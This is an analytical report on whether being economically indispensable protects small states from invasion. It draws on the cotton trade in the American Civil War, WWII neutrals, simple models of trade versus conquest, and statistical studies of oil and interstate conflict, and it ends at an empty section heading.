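# Economic indispensability as protection for small states

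## What it means for a small state to be economically needed

A state is economically indispensable when it supplies something another state needs and cannot soon replace at an acceptable cost. Leaders of weak states have often hoped that this would keep them safe, reasoning that a stronger power would leave them alone, or even defend them, because it could not do without what they sold. People make this argument about Switzerland, which Germany did not invade in the Second World War, and about Taiwan, whose factories make the world's most advanced computer chips.

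At least one government has turned the idea into official policy. Japan's economy ministry, METI, wants to widen the range of Japanese technologies and products that world industry cannot do without, a goal it calls "strategic indispensability". The Stimson Center's *Defining Economic Security* says this is meant to make Japan less vulnerable to pressure from other countries. However, Japan is not a small country by the usual measures, and pressure is a milder danger than invasion.

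### Small in relation to whom

Scholars have argued for half a century about what counts as a small state, trying definitions based on population, economic output and even the perceptions of a state's own leaders. Long (2017), in *It's Not the Size, It's the Relationship*, recommends that they stop looking for a definition and classify relationships instead of countries. When Long wrote, Mexico had 113 million people and the world's eleventh-largest economy, so it is hard to call small, yet it is plainly the weaker side in its dealings with the United States. Long calls the stronger side in such a relationship the "preponderant power".

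For questions of protection, a state is small relative to any state that could defeat it if the two fought alone. The same country can therefore be small relative to one neighbour and strong relative to another. A great power is a state that could defeat many others one-on-one.

Long adds that a relationship may be very lopsided militarily but much less so economically. Small states' hope of gaining safety by being economically useful depends on that difference. The political scientist Brantly Womack, whom Efremova quotes, similarly defines an asymmetric relationship as one in which the smaller side is much more exposed to the larger than the larger is to it, but the larger still cannot dictate the terms by itself.

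### What makes a supplier hard to replace

A supplier is indispensable to the extent that the buyer would suffer badly without the good, has no adequate substitute for it, and would need a long time to switch to something else. The cotton trade of the American South shows how a supplier can judge one of these conditions correctly but misjudge the others.

In an 1858 speech reprinted in Teaching American History's *Cotton is King*, James Henry Hammond, a slaveholding senator from South Carolina, asked what would happen if the South shipped no cotton for three years. He answered that "England would topple headlong" and take the rest of the civilised world with her.

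Cotton was important to the British economy. *Emancipation and Empire* (Beckert, 2004) reports that the United States supplied 77 per cent of the cotton Britain used in the late 1850s, and that cotton yarn and cloth made up close to half of British exports. Contemporaries estimated that between a fifth and a quarter of England's people depended on the industry for their living. That estimate was probably too high, or at least included many dependants and connected trades, because the 1861 census counted only 456,646 cotton workers in England and Wales, 2.3 per cent of the population.

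Importance is harder to judge than such figures suggest. According to a VoxEU commentary on his work on wartime shortages, the economist Mancur Olson argued that only some uses of a good are essential, not the good itself. Between August and October 1943, American bombers largely destroyed the factories around Schweinfurt that held about half of Germany's capacity to make ball bearings, but German war production hardly changed. Much of the supply had gone into machines that could run on plain bearings, so German industry switched those machines over, kept ball bearings for the uses that required them, and quickly rebuilt capacity at scattered sites.

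Olson did not think buyers could always cope with an interruption in supply. They cope best when they are rich, and so have many inessential uses to cut, and when the interruption is only partial. In 1944 repeated bombing of Germany's synthetic oil plants permanently pushed supply below consumption, and by December the plans for the Ardennes offensive relied on capturing Allied fuel. A supplier therefore has the most leverage over a buyer that has little left to cut and would lose nearly all its supply at once.

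Substitutes also differ in quality, so the definition of indispensability has to include the harm done by switching to a worse one. In both Britain and Germany, ball bearings made from domestic materials failed much more often than those made from Swedish steel, according to the World Economic Forum column *The economics of neutral countries during World War 2*. The failures grounded many British aircraft when the air force badly needed them.

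British mills were in much the same position with Indian cotton, which was dirty and difficult to prepare for spinning. India had supplied 17 per cent of Britain's cotton imports in 1860. In *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, Hanlon (2014) recounts that British textile output fell by as much as half when the American Civil War cut off the South, and that inventors began developing machines that could handle the Indian fibre. Simple improvements appeared within a year, and one large manufacturer went through four designs of cotton gin, the machine that separates fibre from seed, in four years. Patents for the relevant machinery peaked three years into the war, by which time Hammond had expected England to collapse. Hanlon calculates that the waste from spinning Indian cotton fell by 19 to 30 per cent between 1862 and 1868.

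A supplier that an invading army can defeat in a few weeks gets little help from a shortage that begins to hurt buyers in the second year. Powell (2021), in *British cotton and the American Civil War*, maintains that the gap in supply was too large to fill at short notice, and puts British yarn production from 1862 to 1864 at 36 per cent of what the market needed. This difficulty helped the supplier, but less than it might have, because the mills entered the war with large stocks. Harrison (2023), in *Economic Warfare*, similarly concludes from the two world wars that cutting off an economy's supplies can do great damage, but slowly.

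### Restraint and rescue

A useful state might be safe because its possible attacker needs it, or because somebody else does.

Restraint protects a small state when the threatening power would itself lose by attacking. Portugal, for example, could not have held off a determined British or German invasion in the Second World War. But it sold wolfram, the ore of tungsten, to both sides, provided Britain with shipping, and let Britain run up a debt that reached 28.6 per cent of Portugal's yearly output by the end of the war. According to the World Economic Forum column, such concessions were valuable enough to make the warring powers respect the independence of the neutrals who offered them. This kind of restraint also requires that the attacker could not get the same benefit by seizing the source.

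Rescue is protection by a third power that needs the small state and would therefore defend it. The Confederacy, formed by the Southern states that seceded from the United States, counted on Britain for this. In June 1861 the *Charleston Mercury*, quoted in the history chapter *King Cotton*, promised "the bankruptcy of every cotton factory in Great Britain and France" unless those countries recognised Southern independence. The South withheld its cotton to force recognition, and a Northern blockade then kept most of it in port. By early 1863 more than 500,000 people in Lancashire, a quarter of the county's inhabitants, were receiving public assistance. Some European officials favoured recognising the Confederacy and breaking the blockade, Beckert notes, but Britain stayed neutral throughout the war.

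A Macmillan textbook gives the usual reasons why Britain did not come to the South's rescue: the stocks left over from a bumper cotton crop in 1860, the new suppliers in India and Egypt, a brisk exchange of British war materiel for Northern grain and flour, and Northern victories in 1862. If Powell is right about the size of the shortage, the new suppliers cannot explain much, and the other reasons have to explain more. Britain needed the cotton, but it also had something to lose by fighting the North. Rescue is generally a weaker protection than restraint because a rescuer has to risk a war, which a state that merely refrains from attacking does not.

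Third powers do sometimes take the risk of defending a threatened state. In 1990 the United States sent forces to the Middle East, initially to deter an attack on Saudi Arabia. The deployment alone doesn't prove that oil was the reason, though oil is the obvious one to suspect.

Senator Hammond also expected the North to show restraint. He told Northerners, "No, you dare not make war on cotton," but the North went to war with the South three years later.

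### Three meanings of "safe"

When people say that a country's usefulness kept it safe, they may mean that no army invaded it, that its government kept control of its own policy, or that its people survived. These outcomes do not always occur together.

According to the World Economic Forum, the wartime neutrals escaped invasion partly by making concessions. Sweden and Switzerland let Germany buy on credit, and in 1945 Germany still owed the Swiss almost 10.7 per cent of a year's national output. Spain promised Germany 100,000 workers, though fewer than 10,000 were ever there at one time. A government that lends to another power out of fear keeps its territory but loses some of its freedom to choose. The loss is a matter of degree, and it can be large even if no fighting takes place.

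A state can also disappear while its people live on. Long observes that most of the small states that vanished did so through integration with others. The inhabitants of a merged or annexed country may keep their homes and work under a new government.

The cotton trade is the hardest case for the idea that being needed protects people. Lancashire's mills depended on the labour of enslaved people, nearly four million of whom gained their freedom only with the American Civil War. World demand for cotton helped keep them captive, because it gave slaveholders a reason to keep them at work and none to free them. Merchants and manufacturers worried that emancipation would ruin the mass production of cotton. When a buyer needs "a country", it therefore matters whether the benefit goes to the government, the owners of the asset, or the people who do the work. Sometimes a buyer needs only the asset,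 such as an ore deposit that any competent workforce could mine.

### Attacks that never came

Suppose a stronger neighbour does not attack an economically useful small state for fifty years. Trade may have protected the small state, but nobody can observe why an attack didn't happen. The neighbour may never have wanted the territory, mountains may have made an invasion too difficult, an ally may have been ready to defend the small state, or the neighbour's army may have been busy elsewhere.

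Peacetime survival is especially weak evidence that being economically needed protects a small state. Long points out that small states have rarely died in the past hundred years, so a state with nothing to sell was likely to survive too. A world war is a tougher test. Of the European states that began the Second World War as neutrals, only Ireland, Portugal, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and Turkey were still independent or unaligned in 1945. The World Economic Forum column credits the sea for Ireland and Turkey and economic concessions for the other four. That division is too simple, because Portugal was also at the far end of the continent from Germany, with Spain in between. A fair test would also compare the survivors with Denmark, Norway, the Netherlands and Belgium, neutral trading countries that Germany invaded in 1940.

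Studying only crises, where someone has actually threatened an attack, avoids this problem but creates a different distortion. Political scientists separate general deterrence, which discourages a rival from making a threat, from immediate deterrence, which discourages a rival who has already made one. By the time a crisis breaks out, general deterrence has failed, and, as Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2024) explain, the challenger will have taken into account whatever it could observe about the defender. Trade is very easy to observe, so a government that fears losing it will mostly not start the crisis, and those that go ahead have mostly decided that they can bear the loss.

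Suppose there are a hundred economically useful small states. Ninety have neighbours who never wanted to attack, eight have neighbours who wanted to but held back to keep the trade, and two were attacked by neighbours who wanted the territory enough to give up the trade. Usefulness therefore protected eight of the ten states that were in danger. A historian who studies crises would find two cases and see usefulness fail in both, while one who counts survivors would find 98 and might credit usefulness with saving them all. Neither could work out the true figure from the count alone.

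*Selection Effects and Deterrence* (Fearon 2002) describes a wide disagreement over how often third powers succeeded in protecting threatened states during crises, which is the situation of rescue. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett counted 34 successes in 58 crises. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reviewed the same cases, accepted only ten as genuine, and found at most two successes. The one they considered robust was an American warning to Turkey in 1964 not to invade Cyprus. Huth and Russett replied that this case did not fit the definition, because Washington had threatened to suspend economic aid rather than to fight.

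Fearon's explanation is that Lebow and Stein kept the cases with the most credible threats. A challenger who presses on against a defender likely to fight is usually very determined, so credible threats made during a crisis will often fail, even if credible commitments prevent many crises from starting. By the same reasoning, a few dramatic failures do not show that being useful to trading partners generally gives a small state no protection.

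Wartime archives are the best place to look for the eight hidden cases, because they may contain an invasion plan and the reasons for shelving it. But officials seldom write down what they all take for granted, and Huth and Russett objected that scholars who judge intentions from documents already know the outcome. Cases of conquest can show that economic value was not enough to protect a particular state, but not how often it is enough.

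Statistics on many countries can show whether trade and peace go together. Whether trade causes peace is harder to establish, since governments and firms may trade more with countries they do not expect to fight. Broadberry and Harrison (2025) faced a related problem in *Do Economic Warfare and Sanctions Work?*, which covers three centuries of attacks on enemy economies. So much else changes during a conflict that the effect of any one measure is difficult to isolate. They used case studies because they judged instances of economic warfare too few and too varied for other methods.

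Formal models can show what a calculating leader would do, given a set of assumptions about costs and gains, but not whether real leaders calculate that way. Official strategies are good evidence of what a government hopes for but not of what its rivals think, as the Confederates discovered. For now, readers can judge forecasts of a war that has not happened, such as one over Taiwan, only by the forecasters' reasons and past record.

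## Theory: when a buyer gains more by trading than by seizing

A stronger power that needs a good can buy it or conquer the place it comes from. The following example shows when buying is the better choice, using invented yearly amounts, all in the same unit.

Suppose the good is worth V to the buyer, compared with going without it, and the buyer pays P. Trade leaves the buyer with V − P. If the buyer conquers the supplier instead, it stops paying P, but only part of the output survives the war and the occupation. Call that part the surviving share, s. The conqueror also bears a cost K for running the asset, keeping a garrison and paying off the war. Conquest therefore leaves it with sV − K, and seizure pays when

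sV − K > V − P,

which is the same as

P − K > (1 − s)V.

The left side is what the conqueror saves by no longer paying for the good, after its costs. The right side is the value that conquest destroys. With V = 100 and K = 35, four suppliers compare like this:

| Supplier | Price (P) | Surviving share (s) | Buyer's gain from trade | Buyer's gain from seizure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | 60 | 0.8 | 40 | 45 |
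| Chip industry | 60 | 0.1 | 40 | −25 |
| Factory district | 60 | 0.6 | 40 | 25 |
| Factory district, higher price | 80 | 0.6 | 20 | 25 |

The mine is worth seizing, because the conqueror saves 25 and destroys only 20. The chip industry is not, because seizing it would save the same 25 but destroy 90. The most the factory district can safely charge is K + (1 − s)V, which here is 75, so it is safe at a price of 60 and in danger at 80. A supplier without competitors can normally charge a high price, but charging more than this limit gives its customer a reason to invade.

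If everything survives conquest (s = 1), the right side is zero and V drops out. The buyer then gains more by seizing whenever P is greater than K, whether the good is worth 100 to it or 10,000. The buyer's need therefore protects the supplier only through the part of the value that a conqueror would lose.

A buyer's greater need can increase the danger of seizure, because prices tend to rise with need. If the mine's owner always charges 60 per cent of V, the buyer gains more by seizing the mine than by trading once V exceeds 87.5. A chip industry that charges the same percentage is safe however large V becomes, because conquest would always leave the buyer with less than trade does.

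### Whether a conqueror can stop paying

Norman Angell, a British writer, thought that a modern conqueror would still have to pay for the conquered territory's goods. *The Great Illusion* (Angell, 1910) starts from the point that a territory's wealth belongs to the people who live there, so a state that annexes the territory also annexes the owners. If Germany took Holland, Dutch merchants would keep their businesses and compete with German merchants from inside the German customs border. In the terms used above, conquest would leave the buyer with V − P − K at best, which is always worse than trade.

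Angell argued that a conqueror who confiscated the property instead would lose more than it was worth. He reasoned that banks and credit tied the rich countries together so closely that confiscation would set off a crisis in the conqueror's own economy.

Angell's main example was Alsace-Lorraine, which Germany had taken from France in 1871. A critic in the *Daily Mail* valued it at $330 million and thought it brought Germany $40 million a year. Angell answered that the province paid the imperial treasury about $5.6 million, the same amount per head as Prussia, and that Germany had to pay the costs of holding it. He also noted that Belgium's 3 per cent bonds stood at 96 and Germany's at 82, as if investors thought their money was safer in a country that could not defend itself. But bond prices depend on much besides the risk of conquest, and Angell granted that lower military spending helped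 the small states' credit.

Just before the First World War, Angell argued that war was irrational. Many people remember him as saying it was impossible, an error that the World Peace Foundation's *The Great Illusion 114 Years On* (2024) corrects. He also saw that a country's wealth could be safer than its independence, and wrote that "the political security of the small states is not assured." On this view, Belgium, which Germany invaded four years after Angell's book came out, might disappear as a state and leave Belgians about as rich as before.

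Angell judged conquest by whether owning Alsace made the ordinary German any richer. This is the weak point in his argument, because a government at war may want ore for shells and care little about the ordinary German. Peter Liberman's 1996 study of occupied industrial countries found that ruthless conquerors could extract a good deal.

Jones (1915), in *The Economics of War and Conquest*, argued more cautiously that a war of conquest could bring some economic gain, but that the expected gain was worth considerably less than the war would cost. This argument depends on K being large. It applies better to great powers than to small states, because a small country with a weak army is cheap to conquer.

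### How much of the output survives

The political scientist Stephen Brooks argued in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest* (1999) that the share of economic value that survives conquest has fallen in the most advanced economies, even if nobody there resists the occupier. He returned to the subject in a 2005 book.

Conquest can yield less now that firms spread production over many countries. An army that invaded a car-making country used to capture nearly everything needed to make a car. Today it might capture only a transmission factory, and would have to build the missing plants, convert others or buy the remaining parts abroad. It could sell transmissions to the factory's old customers for a while, but they would start looking for another supplier, because the factory might be bombed, the conqueror might confiscate their property, and other countries might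 impose sanctions. The factory's foreign owner would stop investing in it, and its technology would soon be out of date.

Occupation creates further problems in economies that depend on knowledge. The most skilled people are often the ones most able to leave. A conqueror can ship machines home, but they are worth much less without the workers who know how to run them. Investors will not put money into risky new products when no law or election restrains the conqueror from taking the profits. The conqueror also has to check that people are working, but a supervisor can't easily tell an engineer who is shirking from one who is thinking about a hard problem, and close supervision tends to reduce innovation. Money is the easiest asset to move. When Iraq occupied Kuwait in 1990, its forces searched the computers of Kuwait City's banks and found that the money had already been transferred abroad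 electronically.

Many of these losses build up slowly, so s is higher in the first year of an occupation than in the tenth. The losses should therefore deter a government that wants to sell cars for decades more than one that needs trucks for next summer's campaign.

Brooks limited the argument to the most advanced economies and acknowledged that too few such countries have been conquered since 1945 to test it directly. The nearest case, Soviet control of Eastern Europe, involved countries whose economies were well behind those of the West. The argument also implies little protection for a state that depends on exporting ore or oil, because a conqueror could still extract them.

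The same changes that lower s can also hurt small states by lowering V, since many multinational firms buy a component from several places to avoid relying on one. A country is best protected if it is a bottleneck, meaning that nobody else can make what it makes and an occupier could not make it there either.

Brooks also described foreign investment as a substitute for conquest. By 1989 American companies owned a quarter of Canada's 500 largest corporations, and Brooks saw no reason for the United States to invade a country where it already controlled so much. In the illustration, foreign ownership would make the expensive factory district safer by returning part of the price to the buyer's country. If 20 of the 80 paid to the district came back as profit, the real price would be 60 and seizure would no longer be worthwhile.

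A small state can also lower s by threatening to destroy the asset if anyone attacks. The threat can work even if the defenders are unlikely to carry it out. Seizing the mine is no longer worthwhile once s falls below 0.75, and a 7 per cent chance that the defenders would wreck it completely is enough to lower s that far.

It is hard to make an invader believe even that. Once the invader has won, blowing up the mine would not make it leave, and the defenders would lose the miners' jobs and the one thing they could have bargained with. An invader can exploit this by promising good treatment to anyone who leaves the charges alone, or it can try to capture the site before they go off. A government can make the threat more believable by laying the charges in peacetime and giving local commanders standing orders to use them. But some assets are hard to destroy for long. Explosives can collapse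 a mine's shafts, but the ore is still there, and the conqueror can dig again.

### Who sets the price

The example so far assumes a fixed price. In practice the two sides bargain over it, and the mine's owner could remove the buyer's reason to invade by cutting the price from 60 to just under 55.

Any government can close its borders to trade, or threaten to. In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that trade gives bargaining power to the side that can better do without it. The economist Barry Eichengreen singles out Hirschman's "influence effect", by which a dominant state arranges its trade so that an interruption would hurt its partners more than itself.

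A difference in size alone usually produces this imbalance. Suppose a trade is worth 10 to each side, and one economy produces 100 a year and the other 2,000. Losing the trade would cost the small country a tenth of its income and the large one a two-hundredth. A small state that sells something irreplaceable may reverse the imbalance. But if it has only one big customer and relies on that customer's spending to pay for food and fuel, it may still give way first.

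Angell argued that commerce made conquest pointless and left small states about as prosperous as large ones, while Hirschman saw commerce itself as a means of domination. A power that can get low prices, cheap credit and political favours by threatening to stop buying has less reason to invade. The wartime neutrals' loans and other concessions fit this pattern.

Economists can now test Hirschman's ideas with modern data. Liu and Yang (2025), in *International Power*, found that countries whose relations are worsening and who expect disputes adjust their trade to gain more power over each other. The paper also measures how much pressure each country could exert by threatening to disrupt trade. According to the Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025), China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy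 would suggest.

If countries prepare in this way, a small state cannot assume that a customer that depends on it today will still depend on it when a war begins. A government planning an attack can first build up stocks and look for other suppliers, which would leave the small state's protection weakest when the attack comes.

Substitution makes a small state safer from a neighbour that wants only its mine, but less safe from one that wants its land. Suppose a new material halves the value of the mine's output to 50, and the owner has to cut the price to 30. Since K is still 35, nobody would now invade to get the ore. But the buyer's gain from trade has also fallen, from 40 to 20, so a buyer that wants the territory for some other reason has less to lose by attacking.

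If a lower price can always make trade the better choice, a small state should never lose its independence over a mine. One explanation for why this still happens is that a promise of low prices is hard to trust. The owner could raise the price again once the buyer's army was busy elsewhere, or a rival power could persuade the owner to stop selling.

### When the buyer expects to be cut off

The political scientist Dale Copeland's *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) centres on the fear of losing supplies. The review essay *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict* describes the old dispute Copeland was trying to settle. Liberals hold that trade promotes peace because it gives states more to lose from war. Realists, who think states care above all about their security, answer that depending on others is a weakness, and that a state may try to escape it by seizing the resources and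 markets it needs. Copeland argues that either can happen, depending on what the dependent state expects. A state that expects trade to continue has good reason to keep the peace, but one that expects to be cut off may decide to fight before it grows weaker.

*Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016) collects three reviews of Copeland's book and his reply, which explains the theory with a small example. Two great powers that do not trade each produce 100. Trade raises the output of one to 110, but its industries come to rely on the other country, so its output would fall to 85 if the trade stopped. Liberals count the 10 it gained, while realists count the 15 by which it would end up worse off than if it had never traded. Copeland adds the two and says that the country's true dependence is 25.

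The same idea changes the result for the factory district, even if the goods and the price stay the same. At a price of 60, trade was worth 40 to the buyer and seizure 25. Now suppose the buyer thinks the trade may stop, leaving it with nothing. If it puts the chance of the trade continuing below 62.5 per cent, the trade is worth less than 25 to it on average, and seizure looks better.

This helps explain how countries can go to war while trade between them flourishes. Copeland describes Germany before 1914 as a state that traded heavily but had reason to think others would shut it out. Japan in 1941 is the book's most detailed case. After the United States cut off its oil, Japanese leaders thought their economy might eventually recover, but that the United States and the Soviet Union would overtake them in regional military power in the meantime.

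One reviewer, Patrick Shea, objected that if expectations drove the decision, Japan should have attacked before the embargo. Copeland replied that governments are reluctant to start such conflicts, and that Japan tried three rounds of diplomacy before turning to war in late November. The illustration also suggests that a buyer does better to wait unless waiting will make the attack harder, because attacking early gives up trade that might have continued.

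The evidence for the theory is weaker than Copeland's totals suggest. Copeland studied 40 periods of great-power politics between 1790 and 1991 and judged that economic dependence mattered in 30 of them. By his count, his theory helped explain 87 per cent of those 30, and the liberal theory only 10 per cent. But Benjamin Fordham, another of the reviewers, pointed out that the sample consists of crises and wars and the years leading up to them, an objection Morelli and Sonno (2017) also make in *On Economic Interdependence and War*. Like other studies of crises, Copeland's misses the cases in which trade kept the peace, so it understates the support for the liberal theory. The case studies are better evidence that fear of a cut-off can lead to war than of how often it does.

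Copeland and Angell disagree most sharply about what leaders want. Copeland assumes leaders care only about the security of the state, not about the wealth of its people. Such a leader might accept every figure in *The Great Illusion* and still go to war if the alternative was falling behind a rival.

The disagreement with Brooks is narrower. Even a buyer that is certain to be cut off gains nothing by seizing an asset that will not work afterwards. Conquering the chip industry would bring in 10 and cost 35, which is worse than going without. The danger Copeland describes is therefore greatest for places that sell things an army can capture intact, such as oil, ore and farmland.

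Those places are often small or weak, and a conflict between other states may ruin them. Richard Maass, the third reviewer, noted that in most of Copeland's cases two great powers were competing to dominate some other region, such as Korea or Manchuria. A small supplier can deliver on time for decades and still be invaded because its customer fears that a rival will seize it first.

### Attackers who do not want the output

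An attacker may care less about using an asset than about stopping a rival from using it. This is denial seizure, and a low surviving share does little to prevent it. Suppose that depriving a rival of the chip industry is worth D to the attacker. Conquest leaves it with D − 25 and trade leaves it with 40, so it attacks if D is more than 65. If it has already lost access to the chips, it has no trade to give up, so it attacks if D is more than 25. If it can destroy the factories with missiles instead of occupying the country, it may lose less than 25 in the attack, which lowers the threshold further.

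If an attacker wants to cut off a rival's supply, a small state cannot deter it by threatening to destroy its own industry, because doing so would achieve the attacker's aim. Being needed by many countries can also make an attack more attractive, because the more a rival relies on the small state, the more the attacker gains by cutting off that rival's supply.

The rival may come to the small state's defence, which would raise K. Fordham observed that the prospect of losing valuable trade discourages two partners from fighting each other, but can also lead one of them to fight a third state that threatens the trade. The rival would lose little by staying out if the mine's conqueror kept selling at much the same price. It has a stronger reason to fight if conquest would ruin the asset or if the conqueror would refuse to sell. The chip industry is therefore more likely than the mine to attract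 a rescuer, although the rescue might destroy the factories.

Finally, the attacker may have non-economic aims. It may regard the territory as part of its nation, want a naval base there, or want to remove a government it dislikes. If holding the territory is worth B to it for such reasons, it will attack the chip-making state when B is more than 65, knowing that it will probably end up with an idle factory. The small state's usefulness makes such an attacker lose more by conquest, but the added loss is limited, and the small state cannot reliably find out whether it is enough to prevent an attack.

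## Statistical studies of trade, oil and war

Oil is among the easiest exports to capture and keep selling. If the share of a state's economic value that survives conquest matters as much as the theory suggests, oil states should be in more danger than other economically useful states. Researchers have tested this using records of fighting since the Second World War, and some have studied whether trade in general keeps countries at peace.

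### Oil near a border

Land is harder for an army to take and hold the further it lies from the border. In *The Geography of Inter-State Resource Wars*, Caselli, Morelli and Rohner (2013) reasoned that if states fight for oil, they should fight most with neighbours whose oil is just across the border. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the final version in 2015.

Their model puts two countries on a line with a border between them. A war redraws the border at random, although a stronger country can expect to gain ground. An oil field changes hands if the new border falls on the far side of it. Each government also has other reasons for and against war, which usually weigh against it because war kills people and costs money. Occasionally they favour it, as when an unpopular government hopes to rally nationalists. War breaks out if either government expects to gain overall.

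If only one of the countries has oil, the owner becomes more cautious because it could lose the field, and its neighbour becomes more aggressive because it could win it. The second effect is larger because most wars look like a bad idea, so a small added incentive will start a war more often than a small added risk will prevent one. In an example with invented numbers, each government has 100 occasions to consider war. Without the oil, war would look slightly worthwhile to the owner on three of them and not quite worthwhile to the neighbour on eight. The oil reverses all of these decisions, so it prevents three wars and causes eight.

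The model leaves out trade, so the neighbour cannot buy the oil. It can therefore show whether a valuable asset attracts attacks, but not whether needing to buy from the owner deters a customer from attacking. The model also assumes that a captured field keeps its full value. Caselli and colleagues write that allowing for some losses would not change the direction of their predictions, but this can be true only if the losses are modest. If a tenth of the output survived, the neighbour would be tempted to attack at perhaps one of the eight moments, while the owner would still hold back at all three, so war would become less likely. By the same reasoning, a chip industry could reduce the risk of war if capture would destroy most of its output.

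To test the model, Caselli and colleagues assembled yearly data from 1946 on 606 pairs of countries that share a border or lie within 400 miles of each other by water. They measured how far each country's nearest oil or gas field was from the other country's border or coast, including fields not yet exploited. They also identified the years in which the two countries used force against each other, in anything from a blockade or border clash to a full war.

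| Where the oil is | Estimated yearly risk of conflict |
|---|---|
| Neither country has any | 3.1% |
| One country has oil, right at the border | 11.6% |
| Both have oil, one at the border and one far away | 8.6% |
| Both have oil, at the same middling distance | 4.1% |

When only one country has oil and it is far from the border, the risk is about the same as when neither has any.

Some countries are more warlike than others, and these might happen to be near oil. To account for this, Caselli and colleagues used country fixed effects, which in practice compare a country's relations with one neighbour to its relations with another. They also controlled for differences in wealth, military strength, democracy, trade and alliances. They tried a stricter test that follows the same pair of countries before and after an oil discovery, but there were too few discoveries and border changes for it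 to work well. Most of the estimates kept their direction but were no longer statistically significant.

Another worry is that governments may have drawn borders with oil in mind. A strong country, for example, could have insisted on a border that kept a field on its own side. Caselli and colleagues first dropped the years after any border change that followed an oil discovery, then also dropped pairs of countries whose border was newer than the discovery. Next they kept only the half of the sample with the most winding borders, which probably follow rivers and mountains. Finally they looked only at countries separated by water, because governments don't choose where their coasts are. Conflict remained more likely when one country's oil was close to the other country, although the estimate was less certain in the smallest sample.

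Few of these conflicts were conquests. Borders moved in only 7.4 per cent of cases where a pair was fighting, and full wars, with at least 1,000 combatant deaths in a year, made up 0.4 per cent of all observations. Caselli and colleagues estimate that the yearly risk of such a war rises from 0.4 per cent for an average pair to 2.6 per cent when one country has oil at the border, but this estimate rests on a small number of wars.

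### Powerful customers as protectors

In *Oil, Blood, and Strategy*, de Soysa, Gartzke and Lie (2011) acknowledge that trade does little to discourage fighting if fighting can obtain the goods. They nevertheless expected oil exporters to be fairly safe, arguing that powerful oil importers do not want anyone to conquer their suppliers and would come to their rescue.

The main model has an exporter, an importer that buys its oil, and a third state that might attack the exporter. A war would interrupt the importer's supply. If the attacker won, it might also be able to raise the price of the oil, especially if it already had oil and now faced one fewer competitor. The importer therefore fights harder for an exporter that sells it a lot of oil. A bigger oil trade makes the exporter a more tempting target but also makes the importer more determined to protect it, and these effects roughly offset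 each other.

The importer could also seize the oil. De Soysa and colleagues think it usually prefers to pay, because governing a distant and unwilling population costs more than leaving the job to local rulers. They add that this could change if oil became expensive enough. The factory district faced the same limit on how much it could safely charge.

One study tested the argument on pairs of states worldwide between 1946 and 1999, counting a state as an oil exporter if oil brought in at least a third of its export revenue. Exporters were no more likely than other states to be the targets of military disputes, and they were less likely to be the targets of wars. The United States and other major powers were also less likely to have rivalries with oil exporters, even though they disagreed with them more often in United Nations votes, which looks like tolerance toward economically useful states.

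The result for wars is fragile, because it loses statistical significance when de Soysa and colleagues leave out a term for pairs in which both states export oil. They conclude that exporters also fight fewer wars with one another, but their reported coefficients indicate the opposite. Iraq was itself an oil exporter when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. De Soysa and colleagues also infer protection from the pattern of attacks, without measuring which exporters had a protector.

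The two papers can both be right, because they classify countries differently. De Soysa and colleagues count a state that depends on oil as an exporter whether its oil fields are at the border or 500 kilometres inland. The average exporter may therefore be in no special danger even if exporters with oil at the border are. Importers also have more reason to prevent the conquest of a whole country than to send troops over a clash at a remote well.

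The small states in this report mostly fear a great power, and the data contain few pairs of a small state and a great power. De Soysa and colleagues made separate estimates for the United States and the other major powers and found them no more likely to use force against oil exporters than against other states. They could not produce the same estimates for wars alone because there were too few cases.

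### Whether states fight for oil at all

Some scholars doubt that oil causes many wars. The political scientist Emily Meierding reviewed earlier research and historical cases and found "little empirical support for the idea that countries fight over control of oil fields" (quoted in Kikuta 2026, *Claimability in International Relations*). Meierding argues that leaders try every other way of getting oil before turning to aggression, and that even then oil is never their only motive.

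This is compatible with the higher risk that Caselli and colleagues found, because neighbours may clash near an oil field without either trying to conquer it, and most of the clashes in the data were small. If Meierding is right, an oil state that sells reliably to any buyer has less to fear from its customers than the simple comparison of prices and costs implies. The customers most likely to attack would be those that can no longer buy, as Copeland argued of Japan.

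Kikuta suggests that the statistical results disagree so much because states rarely try to take a neighbour's oil without a recognised basis for claiming the land. Kikuta therefore mapped the areas that each state could claim under international norms between 1946 and 2024, for example because its ethnic kin lived there or because the area lay in its coastal waters, and combined the map with records of more than 600,000 exploratory wells. Once companies have drilled a given number of wells, whether they find a giant field is largely a matter of luck, so comparing lucky and unlucky places comes close to an experiment.

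Discoveries in general had no significant effect on military conflict. Discoveries in areas that more than one state could claim raised the probability of conflict by 11.69 percentage points, and the effect lasted for decades. This may partly explain the border effect, because oil near a border is more likely to lie on land that the neighbour can claim. It also suggests that a valuable export is most dangerous to a small state when it comes from disputed territory.

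Greed is only part of Kikuta's explanation. The discoveries in disputed areas did not raise fuel production or government revenue, although the states involved built up their armed forces. Kikuta compares two gas fields in the East China Sea, Pinghu and Chunxiao, and emphasizes the role of gas as a national symbol. A government that values a gas field as a symbol may fight for it even if the field would yield little after a war.

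Kikuta also reports that states rarely have anything to fight about. Between 1946 and 2001, only 1.6 per cent of observations of "politically relevant" pairs of states involved military conflict, including threats. Of the observations without conflict, 96 per cent had no recorded dispute, which is another reason not to credit a small state's peace to its usefulness.

Oil can even discourage a government from claiming a territory. Lee argues in *Resources and Territorial Claims* that oil or minerals make it harder for leaders to rally the country behind a claim, because people at home quarrel over who would benefit. Few voters may support a claim to land that would enrich only an oil company and the treasury.

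Researchers also disagree about whether oil-rich states are more likely to start conflicts. De Soysa and colleagues found that oil exporters were more likely than other states to begin minor disputes with countries that do not export oil, and suggested that having a protector emboldens them. Caselli and colleagues found that among neighbours the oil-rich country was less likely to be the attacker, especially when its oil was near the border. They suggest that their result may differ because they focused on neighbours or used stricter controls.

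*Oil and Revolutionary Governments* (Colgan 2010) also found that oil exporters get into more disputes, and linked this to exporters with revolutionary governments. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Colgan's figures show that oil states are 94 per cent more likely than others to start a war. But Kikuta notes that later work by Jang and Smith traced Colgan's results to two countries, Iran and Iraq. More oil money also doesn't reliably make exporters more aggressive. Blankenship, Hasan and colleagues (2024) found that exporters started about half as many disputes when oil prices were high as when they were low.

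### Trade with one partner and trade with many

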